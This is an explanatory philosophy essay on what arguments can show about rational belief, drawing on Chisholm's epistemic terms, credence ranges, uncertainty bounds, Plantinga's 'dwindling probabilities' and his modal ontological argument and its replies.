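# What an argument can establish about the rationality of belief: that a view is reasonable, that it is more reasonable than its rivals, or that denying it is irrational

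## The three goals and what each says about belief, denial and suspended judgement

Someone who argues for a claim may want to show that it is reasonable, meaning that a person with the evidence may rationally believe it. She may want to show that it is more reasonable than a stated alternative, such as its negation or a competing theory. Or she may want to show that denying it is irrational, meaning that nobody with the evidence can rationally believe it is false. People often confuse these goals, partly because the same premises and conclusion can serve all three.

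In an invented hospital case, a patient has a fever and joint pain, and a blood test for a certain infection comes back positive. Her doctor argues that she has the infection because the test is seldom positive in people without it and her symptoms fit. A colleague thinks she has an autoimmune disease and no infection.

If the doctor is answering a complaint that her diagnosis is reckless, she needs to show only that a careful doctor could hold it, and her colleague can go on disagreeing. If the two of them have to choose a treatment, she needs to show that the infection has better support than the autoimmune disease. But she may instead be objecting that her colleague wrote "no infection" in the notes. If he changes this to "infection not established", she has won that argument, although he still does not believe her diagnosis.

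### Attitudes, evidence and defeaters

Much of the vocabulary for sorting out such cases comes from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1916–1999). He held that a person who considers a claim can accept it, deny it (accept its negation) or withhold judgement on it. These attitudes are usually called belief, denial and suspended judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* illustrates them with the theist, the atheist and the agnostic.

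Suspending judgement takes more than having no opinion. A stranger who has never heard of the patient neither believes nor denies that she has the infection, but he has not suspended judgement about it. The philosopher Chris Tucker describes withholding judgement as an attitude of neutrality, and mentions that this can be understood either as resistance to both belief and disbelief or as a state of confidence between them.

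Confidence comes in degrees. Huber observes in *Belief and Degrees of Belief* that we are fairly confident that our computers will start when we press the button, and much more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence and represent it by a number from 0 to 1. They disagree about how credence relates to plain belief.

A person's evidence is what she has to go on. The doctor's evidence includes the test result, the symptoms and what she knows about the test's error rate. Whether her belief is rational depends on this evidence, not on whether the patient is in fact infected. If the laboratory swapped two tubes and nobody could have known, her belief may be rational but false. Alvin Plantinga gives a similar medical example in *Classical Chisholmian Internalism*. He describes parents who, on good authority, put small children on a low-fat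 diet, when such diets in fact harm small children. The parents are mistaken but not to blame. Conversely, a lucky guess is true without being rational. The colleague could also be irrational in denying the infection and still be right. An argument can therefore show that denying a claim is irrational without showing that the claim is true.

A defeater is further evidence that removes or weakens the support a person had for a belief. If the doctor learns that the laboratory mislabelled a batch of samples that morning, the positive result no longer supports her diagnosis, though she has no new evidence that the patient is well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick Chisholm* gives the case of a man who seems to see a unicorn and knows that he has just taken a hallucinogenic drug. Without the drug, his experience would be some evidence that a unicorn was there. Chisholm's *The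 Problem of the Criterion* (1982) treats the senses as trustworthy until something about the particular occasion gives a positive reason for suspicion.

Chisholm's formal version of this idea is strict. Alston (1980), in *Some Remarks on Chisholm's Epistemology*, quotes the definition: a person believes something "without ground for doubt" when no combination of claims acceptable for her tends to confirm its negation. Taken literally, this means that one normal scan would give the doctor ground for doubt even if the rest of the file outweighed it. Alston adds that a person can meet the condition while having no idea whether she does, so the doctor may have no ground for doubting her diagnosis and be unable to tell that she has none.

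### Chisholm's definitions

Chisholm built his terms of appraisal from a single undefined expression, "more reasonable than", which compares two attitudes for a given person at a given time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces three definitions from the first edition of his *Theory of Knowledge* (1966):

- A claim is *acceptable* for a person if suspending judgement on it is not more reasonable for her than believing it.
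- A claim is *reasonable* for her if believing it is more reasonable than suspending judgement on it.
- A claim is *evident* for her if it is reasonable and there is no other claim that it would be more reasonable for her to believe.

"Reasonable" in this sense is a demanding comparative term, because believing a view must be more reasonable than suspending judgement on it. In ordinary usage, a reasonable view is often just one that a person may hold, and the nearest term for that in Chisholm's list is "acceptable". Anyone who uses his definition of "reasonable" to defend a view as permissible therefore has to show more than she needs to.

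The second edition (1977) calls a claim *beyond reasonable doubt* if accepting it is more reasonable than suspending judgement about it. A claim has the weaker status of having *some presumption in its favour* if believing it is more reasonable than denying it. Chisholm's example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, is that the Pope will be in Rome on 5 October five years from now. Popes spend most days in Rome, so belief is more reasonable than denial, but a lot can happen in five years, so suspending judgement is more reasonable still. The encyclopedia's example of a claim that is acceptable but not beyond reasonable doubt involves someone who seems to see something red in questionable lighting. Believing that she sees something red and suspending judgement may then be equally reasonable.

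Chisholm calls a claim "beyond reasonable doubt" if believing it is a better response to the evidence than neutrality, which is a weaker standard than the phrase suggests in a criminal trial, and knowledge requires more. In the second edition the top place goes to the *certain*, a claim beyond reasonable doubt that no other claim exceeds in reasonableness, such as a report of how things now seem to the person making it. The evident moves down a level, and a claim is now evident if it is beyond reasonable doubt and only certain claims are more reasonable to believe. Dascal and Amir, in *Inadequacies of Chisholm's Definitions of the Evident*, trace a further revision in 1979, which makes a claim evident if it is beyond reasonable doubt and no combination of acceptable claims tends to confirm its negation. They argue that the added clause adds nothing, because contrary evidence of that kind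 would give the negation some presumption in its favour, and the claim would then not have been beyond reasonable doubt. This inference looks doubtful, because on the definition of "tends to confirm" that they quote, the negation gains its presumption only if the contrary evidence sums up everything that is beyond reasonable doubt for the person, which a single normal scan in a patient's file, for example, does not do.

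All of this depends on the expression "more reasonable than", which Chisholm explained in different ways over the years. In 1966 he wrote that a rational being with purely intellectual concerns would choose the more reasonable attitude over the less reasonable one. *Reason and Certainty* (1970) points out that we then need to know when a person is rational. In 1977 Chisholm appealed to two requirements that bind anyone who considers a claim: to try to believe it if it is true, and to try not to believe it if it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to two pieces of advice for a gambler, to win many bets and to lose few. Someone who never bets follows only the advice about losing. Someone who sees a small furry animal in the distance does better to believe that it is a dog than to deny it, but does best to suspend judgement, because belief and denial are both poor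 bets.

Later still, as Plantinga reports in *Post-Classical Chisholmian Internalism*, Chisholm reversed the order of explanation. He now held that our primary intellectual duty is to believe reasonably, and he explained reasonableness by the intrinsic value of having a certain belief together with certain evidence. Plantinga complains that this is uninformative because it leaves open what kind of value is meant. The complaint seems fair, though the definitions work whichever explanation one prefers. But they cannot settle a disagreement between two people who rank the attitudes differently on the same evidence. Neither can the 1977 requirements, because they don't specify how to weigh gaining truths against avoiding errors.

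### Whether belief and denial can both be acceptable

Chisholm's definitions alone don't settle whether the doctor and her colleague could both be within their rights if, on the same file, she believes that the patient has the infection and he denies it, but his axioms do.

Chrudzimski (1998), in *Fundamentalizm epistemologiczny*, sets out seven axioms that Chisholm gave in 1980 for "more reasonable than". One makes the relation asymmetric, so two attitudes cannot each be more reasonable than the other. Another says that if suspending judgement on a claim is not more reasonable than believing it, then believing it is more reasonable than denying it. For instance, if agnosticism is not more reasonable than theism, then theism is more reasonable than atheism.

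B stands for believing p, D for denying p, S for suspending judgement on p, and > for "is more reasonable than". Suppose that p and its negation are both acceptable.

1. Since p is acceptable, S > B is false. By the axiom, B > D.
2. Since not-p is acceptable, S > D is false. The same axiom, applied to not-p, gives D > B.
3. Asymmetry does not allow B > D and D > B together.

So belief and denial cannot both be acceptable for the same person at the same time. Chrudzimski works out that seven orderings of the three attitudes remain. The table compares each ordering with the three goals. In the table, as in Chisholm's usage, a claim is "unacceptable" when suspending judgement about it is more reasonable than believing it, and denying p is unacceptable when the negation of p is unacceptable.

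| Order of the attitudes | Is belief acceptable? | Is belief more reasonable than denial? | Is denial unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B > S > D | yes | yes | yes |
| B = S > D | yes | yes | yes |
| S > B > D | no | yes | yes |
| S > B = D | no | no | yes |
| S > D > B | no | no | yes |
| S = D > B | no | no | no |
| D > S > B | no | no | no |

If "irrational" means unacceptable, "denial is irrational" is the easiest of the three goals to establish in this system, though it may sound like the hardest. Denial is unacceptable in five of the seven orderings, including one in which denial is more reasonable than belief. For example, nobody has any evidence about whether the number of stars in our galaxy is even, so suspended judgement is the best attitude, and it would be irrational either to believe or to deny that the number is even. Denial can therefore be irrational simply because we lack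 evidence, so an argument that shows only that denial is irrational gives its conclusion little support.

The nesting of the columns depends on the axiom that links suspended judgement to belief and denial. Chrudzimski defends the axiom by arguing that the orderings it excludes are strange. They all place suspended judgement last or tied for last, and he thinks that neutrality is never the worst response to evidence. He suspects that apparent counterexamples rest on practical or moral preferences. A doctor who must start some treatment tonight may do worse by remaining undecided than by picking either diagnosis, but that doesn't settle what the evidence supports.

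This is persuasive against an ordering in which belief and denial both rank above suspended judgement, but less so against one in which all three attitudes tie. Someone who thinks that the evidence on a hard question lets rational people go either way can also think that suspending judgement is an equally good response. Epistemologists disagree about whether a body of evidence ever allows more than one rational attitude to a claim (permissivism) or never does (uniqueness). Chisholm's system falls between these views, since it allows either belief or denial to tie with suspended judgement but never allows belief and denial to both be acceptable.

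### A range of permitted credences

The following illustration leaves the excluded possibility open so that we can keep it in view. The illustration is not a theory of rationality.

Say that a body of evidence permits a credence if a person with that evidence can rationally have it. Suppose that the permitted credences in p run from a lowest value l to a highest value u. Suppose also that believing p takes a credence of at least t, where t is more than one half. Denying p is believing not-p, so it takes a credence in p of at most 1 − t. Anyone who has considered p and whose credence lies between these two limits suspends judgement. An attitude is rational if at least one permitted credence goes with it. So:

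- Belief is rational if u is at least t.
- Denial is irrational if l is above 1 − t.
- Suspended judgement is rational if l is below t and u is above 1 − t.

Since every credence goes with one of the attitudes, at least one attitude is always rational. *When in Doubt, Withhold* calls this assumption "Optimism". If t is 0.9, belief requires a credence of at least 0.9, and denial requires a credence of at most 0.1. Credences then fall into four ranges, each with a different verdict.

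| Permitted range | Belief | Suspended judgement | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.95 | rational | rational | rational |
| 0.3 to 0.95 | rational | rational | irrational |
| 0.15 to 0.6 | irrational | rational | irrational |
| 0.92 to 0.99 | rational | irrational | irrational |

When the range is 0.05 to 0.95, both the claim and its negation are reasonable. An argument that established only this would defend the view against a charge of irrationality but give its opponents no reason to change their minds. When the range is 0.3 to 0.95, the evidence permits believing the claim or suspending judgement, but not denying it. When the range is 0.15 to 0.6, the evidence permits neither belief nor denial. The evidence requires belief only in the last case, where the range is 0.92 to 0.99.

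The hospital case shows how an argument can shift the range of rational credences. Suppose that before the test, careful doctors reading the same symptoms could rationally put the chance of infection anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. On those credences, denial and suspended judgement are rational and belief is not. Now suppose the test is positive for 90 of every 100 infected patients and for 10 of every 100 others. A positive result is nine times as likely if the patient is infected, so it multiplies the odds of infection by nine. A doctor who began at 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) moves to 0.5 (even odds), and one who began at 0.5 moves to 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1). The rational range is now 0.5 to 0.9. Belief is now rational and denial is irrational. Suspended judgement is still rational, so the colleague may still write "not established".

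A second positive result, from an independent test with the same error rates, multiplies the odds by nine again. The range becomes 0.9 to about 0.99, and suspended judgement is no longer rational either.

Showing that denial is irrational is easily confused with showing that anything short of belief is irrational. The doctor had to raise the lowest permitted credence above 0.1 to show the first, but to 0.9 to show the second. The phrase "you cannot rationally reject this" covers both, so a speaker who has established only the first may seem, to herself and to her audience, to have established that they must believe her. A knockdown argument has to show the second, because it would make both denial and suspended judgement strongly irrational for anyone who understands it and has no reason to doubt her understanding.

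The ranges also show that the goals do not lie on a single scale from weak to strong. When the range is 0.05 to 0.95, belief is reasonable and denial is not irrational, but when it is 0.15 to 0.6, denial is irrational and belief is not reasonable. Whether belief is reasonable depends on the top of the range and whether denial is irrational depends on the bottom, and an argument can move one end without moving the other. In Chisholm's system the goals did form a scale, because an acceptable claim always had an unacceptable negation. The range from 0.05 to 0.95 does not fit that rule, and it is the only one of the four rows with no counterpart in his seven orderings.

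Comparison fits the device less neatly. A natural rule is that a claim is more reasonable than its negation if every permitted credence in it is above one half. The permitted credences that the Pope is in Rome might range from 0.6 to 0.8, which is too low for belief but makes the claim more reasonable than its negation. On the range from 0.3 to 0.95, the rule doesn't rank a claim against its negation, because a person at 0.3 rationally thinks the claim is the less likely of the two, even though believing it is rational on that range and denying it is not. Comparing belief with denial can therefore give a different answer from comparing how likely a claim and its negation are.

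Which attitudes are rational also depends heavily on t. If t is 0.6 and the permitted credences range from 0.15 to 0.6, all three attitudes are rational. If t is 0.99, denial is irrational once the lowest permitted credence exceeds 0.01. A higher t makes both belief and denial harder to justify, so it is easier to show that denial is irrational. People often say they "deny" a claim when they mean they think it unlikely. A colleague whose credence in the infection is 0.15 may talk that way, but if t is 0.9 he has suspended judgement, so an argument that denial is irrational does not apply to him.

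### Belief and high credence

The device assumes that to believe a claim is to have a high enough credence in it. The standard objection uses a lottery in which 1,000 people hold one ticket each and exactly one ticket will win. Each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing, which is above a threshold of 0.9, so the device implies that it is rational to believe of each ticket that it will lose. But if it is rational to believe several things, it seems rational to believe them all together. Someone who did so here would believe that every ticket will lose while knowing that one will win. Raising t does not help, because for any threshold below 1, a large enough lottery creates the same problem.

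One reply is to give up the principle that rational beliefs can always be combined. Another is to say that the ticket holder should not believe outright that her ticket will lose, only that it very probably will. Chisholm's examples give some support to the second reply. In the 1982 text he supposes there is some presumption in favour of the claim that each of us will be alive an hour from now, but that the claim is not beyond reasonable doubt, although its probability for a healthy audience is far above 0.9. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explaining his system, counts it as beyond reasonable doubt that the President is in Washington today, given that we saw him there yesterday, which is surely less probable. If both classifications are right, rational belief does not simply follow probability.

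Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, proposes instead that to believe something is to take it to be settled. That would explain the lottery case, because a person who keeps her ticket until the draw has not treated the question of whether it will lose as settled, however long the odds.

The objection counts against the idea that a high credence is *enough* for belief, but not against the weaker idea that belief *requires* a high credence. The test for irrational denial uses only the weaker idea. If denying p requires a credence in p of at most 0.1, and the evidence permits nothing below 0.15, then denial is irrational whatever else it may involve. The device's two verdicts that depend on the stronger idea are that belief is rational whenever the top of the range reaches t, and that suspended judgement is irrational when the whole range lies above t. A ticket holder who has a credence of 0.999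 that she has lost, but declines to believe it, looks perfectly rational. So a speaker who wants to show that her audience must believe a claim has to show more than that it is very probable.

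## How doubt about the premises limits the conclusion

An argument can fail to make its conclusion reasonable even though each premise is reasonable and the conclusion follows from them, because the premises may be reasonable only when taken separately. When any degree of confidence in p from 0.05 to 0.95 is permitted, for example, a person may rationally believe p or rationally believe not-p, but not both at once. For this reason, Plantinga (2007) says in *Two Dozen (or so) Theistic Arguments* that a rational person must be able to accept all of an argument's premises together, not just each one separately.

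Even then the conclusion may be doubtful, because small doubts about many premises add up, as they do in the lottery.

### The uncertainty bound

In *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995), Dorothy Edgington describes a student who reads on a notice board that either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. He then meets Bright hurrying the other way, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. His argument is valid, meaning that if its premises are true, its conclusion must be true. But the notice may be wrong, or Bright may have forgotten his promise to lecture, so the student cannot be certain of his premises. How sure can he be of his conclusion?

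Edgington answers with a theorem that she credits to the philosopher Ernest Adams. Call the probability that a claim is false its uncertainty, written u. If premises A₁ to Aₙ validly imply a conclusion C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

The proof takes two steps.

1. Because the argument is valid, C can be false only if at least one premise is false. So u(C) is at most the probability that at least one premise is false.
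2. That probability is at most the sum of the premises' separate uncertainties. The sum may be too large, since it counts a possibility twice if two premises are false in it, but it cannot be too small.

If the student gives each of his two premises a probability of 0.99, his conclusion has a probability of at least 0.98. Edgington illustrates the reasoning with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. The matches overlap by at least 0.7 however one lays them lengthwise in the box. Likewise, if two claims have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7.

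The table gives the lowest probability that the conclusion of a valid argument can have.

| Number of premises | Each premise at 0.99 | Each premise at 0.95 | Each premise at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who is 95% sure of each of ten premises may have no more than an even chance of being right about what follows from them, because the premises' uncertainties can add up. In the lottery paradox, the extreme case, 1,000 premises each have an uncertainty of 0.001. These uncertainties add up to 1, and the conclusion that every ticket will lose is certainly false. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences*, point out that this is why the paradox needs a large number of premises.

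Doubt about the premises weakens the argument this much only if no two of them could be false together. If five premises each have a probability of 0.95 and are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 0.77. For ten such premises, it is about 0.60. If the premises are either all true or all false, perhaps because they all come from the same textbook, the chance stays at 0.95 however many there are.

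The bound holds only for valid arguments. Edgington supposes that Mary has a 90% chance of outscoring John in a test, and John an 80% chance of outscoring Sue. Mary must then have at least a 70% chance of outscoring Sue. But if the figures are instead the chances of winning tennis matches, Mary could beat John and John beat Sue while Sue beats Mary, so the two figures don't constrain Mary's chance of beating Sue.

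Many arguments are not valid as they stand, because their premises only make the conclusion likely. Plantinga notes that we can make any argument valid by adding a premise of the form "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion". Doubt about the reasoning then becomes doubt about that premise, and we add it to our doubts about the other premises.

How certain a speaker's premises must be depends on what she wants to show. Suppose again that belief takes a credence of at least 0.9 and denial a credence of at most 0.1. If no rational person can give any of her five premises less than 0.85, then a rational person must give the conclusion at least 0.25. That makes denial irrational but is much too low to require belief. To rule out suspended judgement as well, she needs the conclusion to be at least 0.9 probable on every rational set of credences, so the five premises' uncertainties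 must total no more than 0.1, an average of 0.02 each. Given the lottery, even this may not be enough. To show only that belief is reasonable, she needs just one rationally permitted set of credences that puts the conclusion at 0.9 or above.

### Why the bound is only a floor

A conclusion can be true although a premise is false. The student may be right that Dullard is lecturing even if the notice was about a different week. Let Q be the claim that all the premises are true, and let P(C | Q) be the probability of C on the supposition that Q is true. The total-probability formula is then

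P(C) = P(C | Q) × P(Q) + P(C | not-Q) × P(not-Q).

In a valid argument P(C | Q) is 1, so the first term is the probability that all the premises are true. The second term is the probability that some premise is false but the conclusion is still true. If P(Q) is 0.75 and P(C | not-Q) is 0.6, then P(C) is 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.9.

A critic who casts doubt on a premise lowers the probability that the argument guarantees for its conclusion. To show that the conclusion is improbable, the critic must also show that it has little support from elsewhere.

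### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

The most discussed use of this arithmetic comes from the philosophy of religion. In the section *Why Necessary?* of *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga (2000) considers whether historical evidence alone could justify belief in the central Christian claims, including that Jesus was divine and that his death atoned for human sin. He does not think Christians need an argument from such evidence, since on his account their belief comes through faith. He is mainly criticizing the philosopher Richard Swinburne, who had tried to give one.

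Plantinga introduces the method with the example of a party. Paul has a 0.9 chance of being there, and if he is, Eleonore has a 0.9 chance of being there too, so her chance is at least 0.81. If she comes, Vonnie has a 0.8 chance of coming, and if Vonnie comes, Jim has a 0.95 chance. Multiplying these probabilities gives Jim at least about a 0.616 chance of coming. The multiplication does not assume that the guests decide independently, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps.

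He then sets out the historical argument as a chain of the same kind, with figures that he regards as generous.

| Claim | Probability, given the background knowledge and the claims above it |
|---|---|
| God exists | 0.9 |
| God would make some kind of revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
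| In raising him, God endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extension of those teachings to the central Christian claims is true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The lower ends of the ranges multiply to 0.21, the midpoints to about 0.35, and the upper ends to only 0.52. Plantinga admits it is "ludicrous" to put real numbers on such probabilities, but he thinks vaguer estimates have to obey the same rules. Under his "principle of dwindling probabilities", someone who has shown an intermediate claim to be probable must carry the remaining doubt forward and may not treat the claim as known in the next step. He concludes that if this evidence were all we had, "the only sensible course would be agnosticism".

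That conclusion is stronger than the arithmetic supports. Plantinga himself says that 0.35 is a minimum, which is compatible with a probability of 0.95. He has a good case that this chain could not justify belief by itself. As he says, someone who knows only that a coin has a better than even chance of landing heads should not believe that it will. But to show that the historical evidence as a whole cannot support belief, he would also have to estimate how probable the Christian claims are if a link in the chain fails, and he does not do so.

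### Replies to Plantinga

Swinburne makes this complaint in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, which he took from a 2004 paper. For example, God might have meant to endorse the teaching of the church that Jesus founded rather than the teaching of Jesus himself. The central Christian claims would then be true even though one of Plantinga's links was false. Swinburne concedes that this doesn't help with links that are themselves central claims, such as the resurrection, and that a route of this kind may be improbable. But he argues that one has to add up the probabilities of all such routes before calling the total low.

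He also argues that the objection would count against any long argument in history or science. Suppose 90 widgets drawn at random from a batch of 100 are all red. It seems reasonable to be 90% confident that the other ten are red too. That conclusion takes ten steps, one for each remaining widget, and the steps' probabilities must average about 0.99 for their product to reach 0.9. So the probabilities in a long chain can be very high when the claims fit well together. This answers a general distrust of long arguments but not Plantinga's particular estimates, since scholars disagree about the resurrection far more than people would about the color of the next widget.

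A different reply is that Plantinga's figures rest on different evidence. He treats the probability of God's existence on general background knowledge as an upper limit on everything that follows, but the case for the resurrection brings in new evidence, such as the disciples' testimony, which may also raise the probability of God's existence. Timothy McGrew (2004) argues for this reply in *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?*, as do Timothy and Lydia McGrew (2006) in *On the historical argument*, and Lydia McGrew (2018) summarises it in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*.

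In the hospital case, suppose the doctor begins with a credence of 0.3 that her patient has some bacterial infection, and 0.1 that she has one particular strain. Two independent tests for that strain come back positive, and each result is nine times as likely if the patient has the strain as if she doesn't. The probability of the strain rises to 0.9. The probability that she has some bacterial infection must now be at least 0.9 too, so the earlier figure of 0.3 did not limit how probable the strain could become. Swinburne says he had always introduced his evidence in stages like this.

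The McGrews are right that multiplying probabilities along a chain is correct only if every factor rests on the same evidence. Plantinga starts from Swinburne's estimate of the probability that God exists, which leaves out the testimony. It is less clear how much this omission matters, because Plantinga raises the estimate to 0.9 before he multiplies. If we make God's existence certain and keep the midpoints of his other ranges, the product is still only 0.38. To get much higher, one has to argue from historical detail that his figures for the later steps are too low.

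Lydia McGrew reports that Thomas Crisp has tried to rescue a version of the limit. On the same evidence, a resurrection brought about by God can never be more probable than God's existence. So the testimony can make the resurrection very probable only if it also makes God's existence very probable, and Crisp sees no way to tell how likely such testimony would be if some god or other existed. McGrew compares this to someone who has never heard of Croatia getting an email from a stranger there. The recipient has no idea how likely such a message would be if Croatians existed, but she can reasonably conclude that this one does. The example shows that evidence can be strong even when we cannot estimate how likely it would be if the hypothesis were true, but it does not show that the evidence for the resurrection is strong.

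### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters multiply probabilities along a chain of steps too, as Joe Carlsmith does in his argument about the risk from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also writes about that risk, objects that this method makes almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the objection with the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each.

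By late March Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Arbital grants that a low forecast may have been sensible in 2015, when Trump's success would have surprised many people. The likelier mistake is in the figures for the last two stages. Those figures should have assumed a candidate who had already beaten expectations four times, but it is hard to revise one's estimates as much for an imagined surprise as for a real one. Correcting this error alone raises the forecast only modestly, because a 50% chance of passing each of the first four stages and a 75% chance of passing the rest still give less than a 5% chance of the nomination.

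People also avoid extreme probabilities, which has a large effect over many stages. Ten stages at 0.99 each give a combined probability of about 0.90, but ten at 0.9 give about 0.35. Someone who thought 0.99 was overconfident and assigned 0.9 to each of Swinburne's ten widgets would conclude that the batch probably contained at least one of another colour. A sceptic can exploit this habit by dividing the story into more stages.

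Finally, some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump avoided one by winning enough delegates beforehand. An argument can also have unnecessary steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument* distinguishes linked premises, which support a conclusion only jointly, from convergent ones, which support it separately. For example, Tom says he did not go to Samantha's party, and nobody there saw him. Each fact is a separate reason to think he stayed away, so multiplying their probabilities would make the case look weaker with two reasons than with one.

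Yudkowsky's advice never to estimate a probability in this way seems too strong. The chance that every stage happens is the product of the conditional probabilities, and someone who refuses to multiply them may make the error Plantinga describes, treating each probable step as settled. Listing alternative routes has the opposite bias, toward estimates that are too high. Ten independent routes estimated at 5% each give a total of about 40%, but if the true figure for each is 0.5%, the total is only about 5%.

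Whether Plantinga's complaint or Yudkowsky's applies to a given chain depends on how its author chose the steps and their probabilities. If the conclusion needs every step, and each probability is conditional on the earlier steps and all the evidence, a low product is a good reason to think the conclusion improbable. If the conclusion could come about without some of the steps, the product is only the minimum probability of the conclusion. And if the author estimated each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps had happened, the product may be too low even as an estimate of the chance that they all happen.

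## Arguments that aim to show a view is reasonable

Someone who wants to show only that her view is reasonable can admit that other people may rationally doubt her premises, because she needs just one rationally permitted set of credences that supports her conclusion.

For an argument to show that a view is reasonable, its premises must stay acceptable to a person once she sees what they imply. Plantinga illustrates this in *Two Dozen (or so) Theistic Arguments* with a paradox about properties. Some properties, such as being a property, apply to themselves, while others, such as being a horse, do not. It seems reasonable to accept that applying to itself is a property and that every property has an opposite. But then not applying to itself is also a property, and it applies to itself if and only if it does not. A person may rationally accept all the premises until she notices this contradiction.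 Then she has to give one up, because she is surer that the contradiction is false than that every premise is true.

### Plantinga's modal ontological argument

An ontological argument is meant to show by reason alone that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* credits the first to Anselm of Canterbury in the eleventh century. In *The Nature of Necessity*, Plantinga (1974) defends a version that uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A claim is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, and necessary if it is true in all of them.

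For Plantinga, a being that is *maximally excellent* in a world is omnipotent, omniscient and morally perfect there. A being is *maximally great* if it is maximally excellent in every possible world. He bases this on J. N. Findlay's idea that worshippers do not think of God as merely happening to be wise, good or powerful. Findlay had used the idea to argue against God's existence. Plantinga's argument has four steps.

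1. It is possible that something is maximally great. So there is a possible world, W, that contains a maximally great being.
2. If W had been actual, that being would have been maximally excellent in every possible world. It would then have been impossible for there to be no omnipotent, omniscient and morally perfect being.
3. What is impossible does not vary from one possible world to another.
4. So it is impossible in the actual world, too, for there to be no such being. Therefore one exists.

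Let G be the claim that a maximally excellent being exists, and write ◊ for "possibly" and □ for "necessarily". The first two steps give ◊□G. The third step is the distinctive principle of the modal logic S5, that ◊□p implies □p. So □G is true, and since whatever is necessary is true, G is true.

The S5 principle fails for some notions similar to necessity. If □ meant "we can prove that", the principle would imply that we can prove any conjecture that we cannot prove to be unprovable, which is doubtful. Plantinga thinks the principle holds for necessity itself. Someone might object that "all bachelors are unmarried" would not have been necessary if "bachelor" had meant a beardless youth. He replies that the sentence would then have expressed a different claim, and that the claim it actually expresses would still have been necessary. Some philosophers reject S5, but as *Modal Ontological Arguments*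 explains, the weaker principle that ◊□p implies p would be enough for the argument.

The argument's success therefore depends mostly on the first premise. Readers can easily grant this premise by mistake, because "it is possible that God exists" often means only that God may exist for all we know. Someone who has not yet added 97, 342 and 781 can say that the answer may be 1,120 or may be 1,220. But only 1,220 is possible in Plantinga's sense, since the other answer is false in every possible world. Likewise, an agnostic can say that God may exist without conceding that any possible world contains a maximally great being.

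Plantinga uses the same sum to show that a necessarily false belief can be rational. He imagines adding the numbers four times, making the same mistake each time, and believing that they come to 1,120. His belief is rational, although the numbers could not add up to 1,120. So it may be rational to accept the first premise of the ontological argument even if that premise is necessarily false.

### Plantinga's verdict

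Plantinga thinks that the possibility premise is true and the argument sound, but he does not claim to have proved that God exists. He says a proof would start from premises that nearly every rational person accepts, such as Aquinas's premise that some things move. But a rational person who understood the possibility premise might reject it or remain agnostic. Plantinga (1974) writes in *God, Freedom, and Evil* that the argument establishes "not the truth of theism, but its rational acceptability".

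Plantinga defends the possibility premise by comparing it with other philosophical claims, such as Leibniz's Law, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Some philosophers reject this principle, and Plantinga knows of no compelling argument for it that does not also use it. Yet someone who considers the alleged counterexamples and still finds the principle convincing is within her rights to accept it. He thinks the possibility premise has the same standing, and that philosophers who accepted only what nobody could contest would believe very little.

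Plantinga's comparison with Leibniz's Law makes the premise of the ontological argument look more obvious than it is, because most people who understand Leibniz's Law find it obvious. His other example is a closer match: philosophers disagree about whether there are, or could be, things that are possible but do not actually exist. As with maximal greatness, the claim that there are such things is true if it is possible, and its denial is also true if it is possible. Plantinga knows of no decisive argument on either side, and he thinks a philosopher may accept either. If that is right, he should expect opponents of the ontological argument to have a reasonable premise of their own.

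### The mirror argument

The mirror argument starts from the premise that it is possible that nothing is maximally great. If so, some possible world contains no maximally great being. But a maximally great being in any world would have to be maximally great in every world, including that one. So no world contains one, and maximal greatness is impossible.

Some critics conclude that neither argument is sound. Plantinga answers that exactly one of them must be, because either maximal greatness is possible or no world contains a maximally great being, in which case it is possible that there is none. Other critics point out that we can describe countless properties that are incompatible with a maximally great being, such as being Socrates in a world without one. Each seems possible, so the possibilities that exclude a maximally great being seem to outnumber the one that includes it. Plantinga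 replies that just as many descriptions include such a being, since for any number n we can describe a maximally great being who creates exactly n persons.

In *Natural Theology*, a survey of Plantinga's changing aims, the philosopher Graham Oppy uses the problem of evil to construct an argument that mirrors Plantinga's. Its premise is that possibly no world with the amounts and kinds of evil found in ours contains an omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly good being. In the modal logic S5, if this is possible, it is true, and since our world does contain those evils, no such being exists. Some people will reject the premise, but accepting it does not seem irrational. Oppy therefore argues that if Plantinga's argument shows that theism is reasonable, this one shows that atheism is too.

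Anyone who is certain of S5 and has followed the reasoning must give Plantinga's premise, that maximal greatness is possible, the same probability as the claim that a maximally great being exists. The mirror premise, that there might have been no such being, gets the remaining probability. A person who gives Plantinga's premise 0.95 must therefore give the mirror premise 0.05, so no one in this position can rationally believe both.

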